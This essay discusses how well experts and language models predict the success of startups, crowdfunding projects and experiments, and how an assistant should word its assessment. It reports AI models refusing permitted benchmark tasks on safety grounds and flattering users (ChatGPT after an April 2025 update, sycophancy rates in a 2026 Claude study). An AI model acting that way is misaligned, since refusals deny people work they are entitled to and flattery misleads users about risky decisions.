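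The mentors' opinions also seemed to predict success better in some fields than in others. The published version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, covers 537 of these early ventures and 251 experts. It reports that the experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile, or enterprise software. Scott and colleagues suggest that a software startup can easily change its product, so the idea the mentors read about may not be the one the founders eventually sell. In the 2015 data, each extra percentage point of mentors who were interested went with a success rate 2.1 points higher in the research-heavy fields and 0.9 points higher elsewhere. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

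The clinic user is selling enterprise software, so an experienced person's enthusiasm for her summary, or boredom with it, should hardly change the estimate.

### Judging plans that have already passed a screen

A business plan competition in Nigeria produced the most discouraging results. Twenty judges, chosen for their knowledge of business and local conditions, spent 30 to 45 minutes on each anonymous plan and scored it on ten criteria, including their overall impression of its chance of success. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone compared the scores of more than 2,000 applicants with how their businesses were doing three years later.

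Among applicants who didn't win, the scores did not predict survival, employment, sales or profits. The score and whether the business already existed together explained less than 4% of the variation in any of these outcomes. Winners with higher scores had slightly more employees, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the size of the grant. Machine learning models that could use 566 facts about each applicant did about as well overall as simple models based on characteristics such as age, sex and ability. Even the best models identified only about 20% of the businesses that ended up in the top tenth.

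The judges may have been better than this suggests. An initial screen cut the competition's 23,844 applicants to 6,000 before anyone wrote a full plan. With the weakest applicants gone, the remaining differences were harder to see. The venture capital scores that Kerr and colleagues studied have the same limitation. Experts can be useful for rejecting poor ideas even if they cannot pick the best of the rest.

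One of the judges' marks, for "ability to manage", did predict all four outcomes among applicants who didn't win, mostly by predicting who would have a business running at all. Money made a larger difference. Winners received grants averaging almost $50,000, and 93.6% of them were running a business three years later, compared with 58.4% of the others. Most winners got their grants by lottery, and an earlier analysis of that lottery confirmed that the money itself improved business survival. An advisor may therefore learn more by asking what the user can spend and whether she has run anything before than by studying the plan further.

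### Marking down novelty

Experts also tend to score unusual ideas lower. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned proposals to reviewers, for a total of 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field, so specialists aren't necessarily more sympathetic reviewers.

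Because the assignment was random, Boudreau and colleagues can rule out stricter reviewers as the reason novel proposals scored lower. But the lower scores may still be fair, since novel projects may fail more often. The Canadian inventions provide some evidence of this. Åstebro and Koehler separated out the ideas whose development or sales were especially hard to predict. About 4% of these reached the market, compared with about 15% of the rest. (The paper gives the 4% figure as 0.37, but only 0.037 fits the total of 60 successes.) Uncertainty isn't the same as novelty, though new ideas are usually more uncertain.

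It is reasonable for the advisor to lower its estimate because an idea is unfamiliar, but it should do so only once. If it starts from the 4% base rate for uncertain inventions, that figure already includes most of the risk of doing something unfamiliar. Lowering the estimate again because the idea seems strange would count the same risk twice and could easily lead the advisor to wrongly dismiss the idea.

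### When nothing similar exists

A critic could say that estimating from similar cases works only for ideas that aren't very new. Scott and colleagues quote the economist Kenneth Arrow, who compared innovations to new species. We are interested in how each differs from what already exists, and that difference is the hard part to predict. If an idea is the first of its kind, counting past cases seems to leave out what matters most.

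The usual reply is that the idea's parts have precedents even if the whole doesn't, and so does the type of venture. Suppose a user wants to sell dairy farmers a collar that detects illness from changes in a cow's call, and nobody has tried this. Companies already make collars with sensors that survive in a barn, and farmers buy some of them. The project is also a familiar type of venture, a physical product from an independent inventor with uncertain development, so the Canadian figure of 4% is a reasonable starting estimate.

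The advisor can then put rough numbers on the familiar parts. Say there is a 90% chance that the collar can record usable sound, and a 30% chance that enough farmers will buy it if it works, which gives a combined chance of 27%. The remaining question is whether sick cows sound different early enough for a warning to help. If the attempt is worthwhile to the user only with at least a 10% chance of overall success, the chance of that last part must be at least 0.10 / 0.27, or 37%. She should record some cows before she designs a collar, and the advisor can see this without knowing the true figure.

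However, multiplying the chances of the parts works only if each chance assumes that the earlier parts have succeeded, and the parts may depend on each other in ways nobody has noticed. Farmers might pay for a warning two days ahead but not two hours ahead, so the 30% can't be settled until the recordings are done. The only reference class for the new part itself is something as vague as "untested hunches about animals".

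A base rate for the type of venture gives every unfamiliar farm device the same 4% chance, whether the device is brilliant or useless. It is also unreliable for inventions that create their own market. Scott and colleagues point out that the technologies in their sample were mostly less radical than the telephone or the computer. A base rate from ordinary startups would have been a poor guide to either, because nobody could have learned from past sales how people would use a telephone once their friends had one.

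For an idea like that, the advisor should say that its estimate is for the type of venture and gives almost no information about this particular idea. The collar's inventor would learn more by recording the cows in one barn for a month, noting which ones fall ill, and having someone who doesn't know which those are listen for a difference.

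## How well AI predictions about ideas have matched outcomes

When an advisor adjusts a base rate for the details of an idea, it relies partly on its own judgment. Researchers have tested that judgment by having language models predict the outcomes of crowdfunding projects, startups and experiments. The models were good at predicting which crowdfunding projects would raise more money, but much worse at predicting laboratory results. Few of the studies checked whether the models' stated probabilities were accurate.

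### Picking the more popular project

The cleanest test used projects whose results nobody knew yet. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested models on 30 American technology projects that launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in late 2025. GPT-5 summarized each project in about 500 words, leaving out its name and the money raised so far. Nineteen models then read the summaries two at a time and chose the project that would raise more. Each model judged every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons (30 × 29), and a project's wins determined its rank. The researchers published the predictions before the results were known.

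Managers and investors did the same task. The 346 managers, recruited online, each made three of the 870 comparisons, and together they covered them all. The three investors, who had MBA training, ranked the 30 projects on paper while on camera, without using AI. The table compares the rankings with the money each project raised. A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking exactly matches the order by money raised, and 0 means no relationship.

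| Who made the ranking | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers together | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Thirty projects is a small sample, and even the gap between Gemini and the best investor falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Gemini also had the best result of 19 models, and the top result in a large group is usually due partly to luck. When Csaszar and colleagues tested the models again on 26 other projects, Gemini's correlation fell to about 0.63, and a version of GPT-5 led with about 0.69. The two Claude models ranked near the bottom in the first sample despite doing well on most general tests, so a model's reputation is a poor guide to how well it predicts outcomes.

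Part of the task is also easy. The paper lists the 26 projects in the second sample with their categories and the money they raised. One simple rule is to pick a physical product over an app, a website or other software, and to flip a coin when both projects are of the same kind. This rule gets 140 of the 168 pairs with one project of each kind right (83%), and about 67% of all pairs on average. It has an unfair advantage because it was chosen after seeing the results, but it requires no reading and does as well on this sample as the best investor did on the first. The best models probably did better than the rule, since a correlation of about 0.7 corresponded to getting 78% of pairs right in the first sample.

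A good overall ranking can also miss the few projects that matter most. The amounts raised ranged from $10 to $481,926. The managers' top five picks raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's top five picks raised 50% as much. The managers made most of their mistakes among mediocre projects, where mistakes mattered little.

Combining rankings hardly helped. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. Running the same model ten times also made little difference, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. If the runs have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, ten of them contain about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9), or 1.1 independent runs. Ten similar answers from the same assistant therefore shouldn't count as ten independent opinions.

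*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions* (Doshi and colleagues, 2025) found a larger benefit from pooling. When language models ranked business models, single rankings were often inconsistent and biased, but averages across several language models and prompts came closer to the rankings of human experts. Agreement with experts doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, since one of the Kickstarter investors, who also had relevant expertise, ranked the projects little better than chance.

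### Raising money is different from working

Kickstarter backers pay for a product before they receive it, so a campaign can succeed even if the product doesn't work. For example, a model would have been right to predict that Fontus's self-filling water bottle would raise a lot of money, even though the bottle couldn't do what its makers hoped. The second Kickstarter sample includes a machine that makes alkaline water from air, which raised $414,222. That is good evidence that people want such a machine, but it doesn't show how much water the machine makes.

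Other studies use an investor's decision as the outcome. In *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*, Katcharovski had language models score 600 pitches from the television show Shark Tank, where the known result is whether the investors made a deal. A model that predicts these deals well has learned how investors judge pitches, including any mistakes they share.

Funding has some connection with success, partly because money keeps a business alive, as the grant lottery in Nigeria showed. But an advisor that has only predicted funding should say so, because a hopeful user could easily mistake "this will probably attract backers" for the broader claim "this will probably work".

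### When the model has already seen the result

Outcome leakage happens when a model has access to the result it is supposed to predict, usually because the result was in its training data. A model trained on reports of a startup's bankruptcy can "predict" the failure by retrieving it. This makes the model look better at forecasting than it is, and the advantage disappears for ideas that nobody has tried.

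In preregistered experiments, Kleinert and colleagues gave language models 171 archived pitches and compared the answers with the money the ventures raised, whether they survived, and human investors' opinions. The models' answers matched the fundraising results well. They also seemed to predict survival, but mostly because the models had already been exposed to online information about some of the ventures.

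Extra information sometimes improved the models' evaluations, but it could also make them anchor on an initial figure or adopt the majority opinion. An assistant should therefore be careful about how much weight it gives a user's report that a mentor loves the idea.

To try to remove the leakage, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) built *VCBench* from the education and careers of 9,000 startup founders, mostly American, using only information from before each company started. A founder counted as successful if the company raised more than $500 million, or was acquired or went public at a value above $500 million. Only 810 founders (9%) succeeded. The profiles contain little about the companies' ideas beyond the industry, so the test measures how well a model judges founders.

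The researchers removed names, places and dates, replaced the exact length of each job with a range, and asked models to identify 300 of the successful founders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, searching the web, identified 77% of them when only their names were hidden and 15% after all the changes. DeepSeek-R1's identification rate, without web access, fell from 17% to 1.3%.

Leakage changed the predictions too. When o3 saw the profiles with only the names hidden, it found 20.6% of the successful founders, compared with 7.0% from the anonymous versions. The fuller profiles also contained more useful detail, but Chen and colleagues suspect that leakage explains most of the gain.

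Leakage can help a model even if it doesn't remember how the company did. In small tests, models identified successful founders about three times as often as unsuccessful ones, so recognizing a founder is evidence of success, with a likelihood ratio of about three. At a base rate of 9%, recognition alone would raise the chance of success to about 23%.

Nine models judged the anonymous profiles. These four show how different their standards were.

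| Model | Share of its picks that succeeded | Share of successes it picked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% |

DeepSeek-V3 picked about 42 founders, of whom 24 succeeded, and missed the other 786 who succeeded. Its "yes" was informative, but an advisor that treated its "no" as a reason to give up would have discouraged nearly everyone who went on to succeed. With so few picks, even a little remaining leakage could matter. If DeepSeek-V3 recognized 1.3% of the successful founders, as DeepSeek-R1 did, that would be about ten people. Chen and colleagues checked the reasoning in one part of the data and found no sign that the models had identified anyone.

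In reality, about 1.9% of similar startups succeed by this definition, compared with 5.6% of those that leading venture capital firms back, a rate 2.9 times as high. Chen and colleagues multiplied the benchmark's 9% by 2.9 to get a human score of 26%, slightly below GPT-4o's 29%. Likelihood ratios are a better way to convert between base rates, and they are about 3.1 for the firms and 4.2 for GPT-4o. At the real base rate, about 7% of GPT-4o's picks would succeed. That might be better than the investors' 5.6%, though investors can't back every company they like.

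An outcome the assistant remembers is still a useful precedent for someone with a new idea, as long as the assistant names the company so the user can check what happened. The assistant shouldn't turn the memory into a low probability and present that as its own judgment of the idea.

### Good rankings with bad probabilities

Even if an assistant correctly ranks a project above most of its competitors, the user still doesn't know whether it will succeed. In the second Kickstarter sample, a phone case that weighs six pounds raised $26,113, more than 21 of the other 25 projects, so a perfect ranking would have put it fifth. But Kickstarter pays out only when a project reaches its goal, which six of the 26 projects did, and the phone case received nothing because it missed its $75,000 goal.

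An advisor can rank ideas correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. If it gives three ideas chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, and their real chances are 2%, 4% and 6%, the order is right but every estimate is ten times too high. AUC doesn't detect this error because it depends only on the order. In the clinic example, where the user breaks even at a 20% chance, the error could cost her $40,000.

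Ihlamur and colleagues built a benchmark, PHBench, from Product Hunt launches. They asked three Gemini models to estimate the chance that the company behind each product would raise a Series A round within 18 months. To prevent leakage, they withheld the product's name and description and gave the models only 11 rounded or general facts, such as its category, upvotes and number of makers. They also gave the models the base rate, 0.78%. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on past launches. The test covered 6,753 launches, of which 53 led to a Series A.

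One of the scores was average precision. It is calculated by finding, at each success in the ranked list, the share of launches so far that succeeded, and then averaging those shares. A random order scores about the same as the base rate.

| Forecaster | Average precision | AUC | Average stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.825 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.034 | 0.713 | 0.5% |
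| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.023 | 0.725 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.022 | 0.697 | 1.3% |
| Random order | 0.008 | 0.500 | 0.8% |

All three Gemini models ranked launches much better than chance, but none beat the regression on either measure. Ihlamur and colleagues point out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable of the three, had a much lower average precision than Gemini 3 Flash. But its AUC was slightly higher, and such differences are unreliable with 53 successes, so the two models may be about equally good.

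Gemini 2.5 Flash's probabilities add up to about 88 expected successes and Gemini 3 Flash's to about 34, when the true number was 53. So the older model was too optimistic and the newer one too pessimistic, although both had the base rate. Ihlamur and colleagues suggest that later training may have overcorrected for overconfidence. A correction that fits one version of a model can make the next version's predictions worse. For example, dividing all the probabilities by 1.7 would fix Gemini 2.5 Flash's average without changing its ranking, but would make Gemini 3 Flash even more pessimistic.

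A model's average prediction can match the overall success rate even when the model is poorly calibrated. It could give strong launches too low a chance and weak ones too high a chance, and the errors would cancel out.

The comparison somewhat favors the regression, which was fitted to 47,071 past launches and used many more facts about each one. The Gemini models were given no examples and no description of the product. The outcome data are also incomplete. About 80% of the launches with working websites had no match in the funding records, and the researchers counted all of those as failures, though some may well have raised money.

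The best trained system shows why a score needs to be checked on data that wasn't used to choose the system. Ihlamur and colleagues tried 144 configurations and combined the three best, which reached an average precision of 0.126 on the 6,753 launches used to choose them. On launches kept separate, the combination lost most of its apparent skill and scored 0.037, though it still beat the regression, which scored 0.024 on the same launches.

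### A good argument can come with a poor forecast

In *DIALECTIC*, Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects facts about a startup, writes arguments for and against investing in it, criticizes and rewrites them, and turns the strongest ones into a score. They tested it on 259 European startups that five venture capital funds had considered in 2021, using information from before each investment decision. About 25% of the startups later raised a Series A or a later round.

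Bae and colleagues report that the system matched the precision of human investors. But the investors had backed only six of the 259 startups, and two of those succeeded, so one more success would have raised their precision from 33% to 50%. The system's overall ranking is more informative. On the 130 startups in the final test, the area under its precision-recall curve, a measure very similar to average precision, was 0.24. A random order would score about 0.25, the base rate.

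On the 129 startups that Bae and colleagues used to tune the system, predictions improved for the first two rounds of criticism and then got worse, while the system rated its own arguments more highly with every round. The study therefore gives users no reason to assume that a careful list of pros and cons leads to an equally careful verdict, at least with GPT-5 mini, the small model it used.

### Which research idea will work better

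Research ideas offer a better test of AI predictions about whether something works, because experiments can settle the question. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and had a language model predict which would do better on a set of standard tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searched earlier papers. This system picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

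Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. A model that guessed separately each time would score 25%. The untrained models scored about 50%, so calling them no better than random guessing, as Wen and colleagues do, may be too harsh. GPT-4.1, which scored 52%, may have some skill that its inconsistent answers obscure. A user would still see that inconsistency if the assistant preferred whichever idea she mentioned first.

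Wen and colleagues also compared their system with 25 experts on 45 pairs of ideas about language models. The system got 29 right (64.4%). The majority vote of five experts on each pair got 22 right (48.9%), and the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, got 27 right (60%). Experts did worse when the more mathematical idea was the worse one. The system's accuracy barely changed when the older idea was the better one, so it doesn't seem to have relied only on the tendency for new methods to win in published papers, though it may have learned other patterns in those papers.

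A smaller test was closer to what an advisor does. Researchers had carried out 35 unpublished ideas, about half of them from an AI, spending about 103 hours on each. The system predicted whether each idea beat the existing method. It was right on 21 of the 33 ideas that did not tie (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. New methods often fail, so always predicting that the existing method would win might also have scored well.

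*The Ideation-Execution Gap* shows how much an appealing description can mislead expert reviewers. Researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts produced the other 19. One group of reviewers rated the written ideas and another rated the finished projects, neither knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average ratings out of ten.

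| Rating | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI's ideas were rated well ahead on paper but slightly behind later, although the later difference could be due to chance. For most ratings, the scores on paper correlated only weakly with the later ones, and for excitement about the AI's ideas, the correlation was negative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may have better ideas. Still, an assistant that rewrites a user's plan before judging it should be careful, because the new version may look more promising without being any more likely to work.

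### Predicting laboratory results

Outside AI research, the evidence is less encouraging. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) turned recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 questions, each describing the set-up and measurements and asking for the result. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were right between 14% and 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. Many questions asked for a number or a written explanation, so random guessing would not score 50%.

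The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. They rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment, and they were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however they rated predictability or their own confidence. Sehwag and colleagues call this a difference in calibration, but a predictability rating isn't a probability, so strictly speaking the ratings show that the experts could tell their good predictions from their bad ones. That ability is very useful in an advisor, because a user can act on the good predictions and test the rest.

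Background notes that experts prepared, mostly from earlier studies, raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points, but notes that the models wrote themselves often lowered it because they introduced irrelevant details and misleading assumptions. An assistant predicting the result of an experiment should therefore look up measurements from similar experiments instead of relying on memory.

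*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests newer models on experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and keeps each result hidden until the model has made its final prediction. Only 28 of its 116 tasks allow a comparison of all 13 model set-ups, mainly because Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused to finish most of their runs on safety grounds. An assistant that refuses to answer a user's question on safety grounds should say that the refusal is not a judgment about whether the experiment would work.

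Predicting how people behave may be easier. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a 2026 Nature paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues, which reports that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. This fits the Kickstarter result, since models are trained on a great deal of text about what people buy and believe, while a new chemical reaction may have no such record.

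### What to state with confidence and what to hedge

AI systems have become very good at general forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus, a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in spring 2025. The venture studies and SciPredict mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably underestimate what current models can do.

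Skill at forecasting on Metaculus may not carry over to judging a user's idea. Forecasting questions have precise wording, a closing date and usually plenty of public information on the subject. An untested idea may exist only in a conversation, and its success depends partly on how well the user carries it out. Metaculus also compared teams, while a user usually has one assistant.

An assistant can be fairly confident when it judges which of two versions of an idea will appeal more to a given audience. If the clinic user has written two descriptions of her software, it can tell her which is likely to attract more interest. It should first compare the descriptions in both orders and, if its answer changes, tell her that it has no clear preference. A current model may also be able to say which of two research methods will work better, but the best evidence for this comes from a specially trained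 system, so the user should treat the answer as a suggestion about what to try first.

The assistant should be much more careful about estimating the chance that one particular idea will succeed. For the clinic software, the base rate and the pre-orders are a better basis for that estimate than the assistant's impression of the plan. If it has only that impression, it can say that the idea seems stronger or weaker than most, and that it doesn't know how much this changes the chance of success. It should also be careful about predicting whether a business will survive for five years, because much of the models' apparent success at predicting survival comes from leakage.

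Confidence is hardest to justify when the answer depends on a measurement that nobody has made. The farm collar works only if sick cows sound different early enough, and a model's guess that they probably do is very weak evidence. The assistant should say that it can't tell. If it finds recordings from a similar study, it can make a prediction and cite them, so the user can judge how closely those cows resemble her own.

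## Writing the assessment so that the user can act on it

A careful estimate is wasted if the user can't tell from the answer what to do next. A usable answer has five parts, usually best in this order:

1. The verdict, as advice about a specific decision.
2. The chance of success, as a probability or a range, with success defined.
3. The key assumption that decides the matter.
4. The cheapest test of that assumption.
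5. The result that would change the verdict.

The verdict should be specific enough to act on, such as "Don't spend your savings yet." "Promising" is too vague, because the clinic user could take it as advice to make a few phone calls or to quit her job. She can see from the probability how close the decision is, and she can use the last three parts to check the advice without having to trust the assistant.

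Suppose she hopes to raise a Series A round, which would be worth $200,000 to her, so she still breaks even at a 20% chance. Five small practices have signed pre-orders but paid nothing. Based on similar launches, her chance is about 11%, and the biggest doubt is whether small practices will pay. She can test this within a week by asking each of the five for a $200 deposit.

To see whether the result could move her across the 20% line, suppose that, among ventures in her position, 80% of those that will succeed would collect at least three deposits, and 20% of those that will fail would. Three or more deposits then multiply her odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and fewer multiply them by 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25:

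0.123 × 4 ≈ 0.49, a chance of about 33%

0.123 × 0.25 ≈ 0.031, a chance of about 3%

She would go ahead after the good result and stop after the bad one. The probability of the good result is 0.11 × 0.8 + 0.89 × 0.2, or about 27%, so she will probably stop. Free letters of interest would be a worse test. If 60% of future failures could also collect three letters, collecting them would raise her chance of success only to about 14%, which wouldn't change her decision.

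### Three replies to the same founder

She writes that she has five pre-orders and $40,000 and needs a 20% chance to break even, and she asks whether the idea will work. Here is a flattering reply.

| Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|
| "What a brilliant idea!" | Praises the idea before examining it |
| "Late cancellations cost clinics money, and you've spotted a solution everyone else missed." | Joins a true claim to a false one, since many large hospital systems already use such software |
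| "Five pre-orders prove the demand is there." | Treats unpaid promises as sales |
| "With your drive, I'm sure you'll succeed." | Implies near certainty without defining success |
| "Shall I draft your launch plan?" | Moves her towards spending money before any test |

A dismissive reply could go like this.

| Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Honestly, I'd drop this." | Gives a verdict on every version of the idea at once |
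| "Big hospital systems already have this software." | States a fact about customers she isn't trying to reach |
| "Most startups fail." | Gives a base rate with no number, reference class or definition of failure |
| "You'd also have to handle insurers' approvals." | Adds a requirement that small practices may not have |
| "Keep your savings." | Gives sound advice about the $40,000 but ignores cheaper ways to find out more |

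And this is a well-reasoned one.

| Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Don't spend the $40,000 yet, but do run a test that costs almost nothing." | Gives separate verdicts on the two decisions she faces |
| "I'd put your chance of raising a Series A within 18 months of launch at about 11%, and it could be anywhere from 2% to 20%." | Gives a probability and a range, and defines success |
| "That's based on similar product launches, and it's lower if you might not finish the software." | Shows where the number comes from and what it leaves out |
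| "The technology isn't the problem, because large hospital systems already text patients about free slots." | Settles a question she can stop worrying about |
| "It comes down to whether practices with one or two doctors will pay, when a receptionist can fill gaps by phone." | Names the deciding assumption and the reason to doubt it |
| "This week, ask your five practices for a $200 deposit each, refundable only if you don't deliver." | Proposes the cheapest test |
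| "If three or more pay, your chance is about one in three and I'd start building; if fewer do, it's about 3% and I'd stop." | Says in advance what would change the verdict |

The dismissive reply gets the main decision right, since an 11% chance doesn't justify spending $40,000, but it gives her no way to find out whether she is an exception. If the well-reasoned reply also rests on a bad estimate, five phone calls will probably help her discover the error.

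The last reply contains no praise, but the assistant could truthfully tell her that she has got further than most. Based on the figures behind the 11% estimate, only about one launch in nine would have five pre-orders.

### Proposing a test that could fail

Models differ in how well they design such tests. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a benchmark called Lit2Test, which contains 200 groups of four machine learning papers. Each group leaves open a question that a small experiment could settle. Four models proposed an experiment for each group. Every proposal had to state the gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest test that could decide it, the one measurement that mattered, and which results would support or refute the hypothesis.

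Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the proposals two at a time without being told which model had written them. It judged all 1,200 pairs in both orders. The researchers left 250 pairs out of the ranking because the verdict changed with the order or at least one verdict was a tie.

| Model | Won | Lost | No stable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 424 | 49 | 127 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 347 | 119 | 134 |
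| GLM-5 | 118 | 343 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61 | 439 | 100 |

A second AI judge from a different company ranked the four models in the same order. The models differed mostly in how small and practical the test was and whether the measurement suited the hypothesis. They differed much less in whether they stated a result that would prove them wrong. When the judge scored 90 of the pairs part by part, in both orders, it found a difference on this point in only 33 of 180 judgments.

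In one case, two proposals had nearly the same hypothesis. One relied on a broad score that could have improved for many reasons, and the other measured the specific effect the hypothesis predicted. The judge and most of the human annotators preferred the specific measurement. For the clinic software, the broad score would be the number of empty slots filled, which could rise because the receptionist tried harder that month. Deposits measure willingness to pay more directly, since a practice could fill every slot and still refuse to pay.

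Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the ranking reflects only whose tests looked better designed. The AI judge was also instructed to reward small, decisive tests, which may partly explain why size mattered so much. Three computer science students judged a sample and agreed with each other only modestly (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge matched the students' verdict in 34 of the 39 cases where they reached a clear majority and it had been consistent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are no longer their makers' best models, so current assistants may well do better.

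Requiring proposals to state what result would refute them did not by itself make the judge rate them higher. But it lets a reader check a proposal against that result later. If the clinic user agrees beforehand that fewer than three deposits would refute the idea, a bad week will be harder to explain away.

### What developers ask of their assistants

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version), a model that critiques someone's ideas should act as "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. OpenAI rules out even white lies that spare someone's feelings. Deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding also counts as a form of lying. A user can still ask for a one-sided case, as the clinic user might when she prepares a pitch.

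According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a later update to the document, on August 18, 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Premises matter when users ask about new ideas, because a founder who writes "since clinics are desperate for this, how should I price it?" has assumed the demand she needs to test.

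Anthropic gives Claude similar guidance. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to engage critically with speculative ideas instead of offering empty validation. It also counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate someone, as a breach of honesty. In the August 2025 system prompt (the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation starts), Anthropic told Claude to evaluate users' theories critically, point out flaws and missing evidence, and avoid opening a reply by calling the user's idea great.

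These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "a north star for intended behavior", and after the April 2025 update, ChatGPT flattered users even though the Spec already discouraged flattery.

The programmer Simon Willison, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, quotes Anthropic's 2026 study of people asking Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly and gave praise "proportional to the merit of ideas". It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, so the rate for the other subjects combined must have been below 9%. That is encouraging, but a classifier can miss flattery, especially when it can't tell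 how good an idea is.

### Verdict first or strengths first

One of OpenAI's examples is about a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The approved reply starts with what is good about the poem and mentions the syllables in its second paragraph. The rejected reply is similarly warm but never mentions the syllables.

It makes sense to start with the idea's strengths, because people who feel attacked may stop listening, and naming specific strengths helps the user see what to keep if she changes her plan. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often read even neutral replies as approval, so she could easily take several warm opening sentences as a yes.

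Putting the verdict first reduces that danger only if the rest of the reply agrees with it. Zyskind's systems often blurred a clear opening judgment when they then described earlier work.

A language model writes its reply from start to finish, so if the verdict comes first, the model could commit to it before weighing the evidence and then defend it. Models that reason before replying can avoid this by reaching the verdict during the reasoning and then opening the answer with it. The verdict should come first when a user is about to spend her savings, though starting with the strengths does no harm in feedback on a haiku.

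### A percentage or a phrase

In 2025, OpenAI's default was for models to express uncertainty with phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" rather than percentages, unless the user or developer asked for numbers. For uncertain quantities, OpenAI allowed rounded figures and ranges, such as 100–150 extinct species instead of exactly 127.

Phrases are less likely than numbers to be mistaken for measurements. A founder who reads "11%" may forget that the range was 2% to 20%, or that the number referred to a Series A round. But people interpret the same phrase very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, they gave figures ranging from 20% to 80%.

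An assistant can often avoid giving an estimate that looks too exact by comparing the idea's chance of success with the chance the user needs. It could tell the clinic user that her chance is "well short of the one-in-five chance you'd need to break even," which is enough for her to act on. But she has already given a number of her own, so she would probably welcome one in return. For the collar that listens to sick cows, it is more honest to say "I can't tell until you record some cows" than to give a percentage.

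OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking works for factual questions, such as the population of Paraguay, but is hard to apply to forecasts, because one company's success or failure doesn't make an estimate of 11% right or wrong. An assistant that counted a forecast as wrong whenever the less likely outcome occurred would have a reason to give no estimate for risky ideas, whose inventors most need one.

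### Criticism the user didn't ask for

Suppose the clinic user asks only for a web page to advertise her software. She may already have thought about whether clinics will pay, and she may reasonably resent a lecture about it. The assistant's objection could also be wrong, as GPT-4o's objections often were when it reviewed correct programs. But if the assistant writes cheerful advertising without mentioning its doubt, she may take its help as agreement, and she could lose $40,000.

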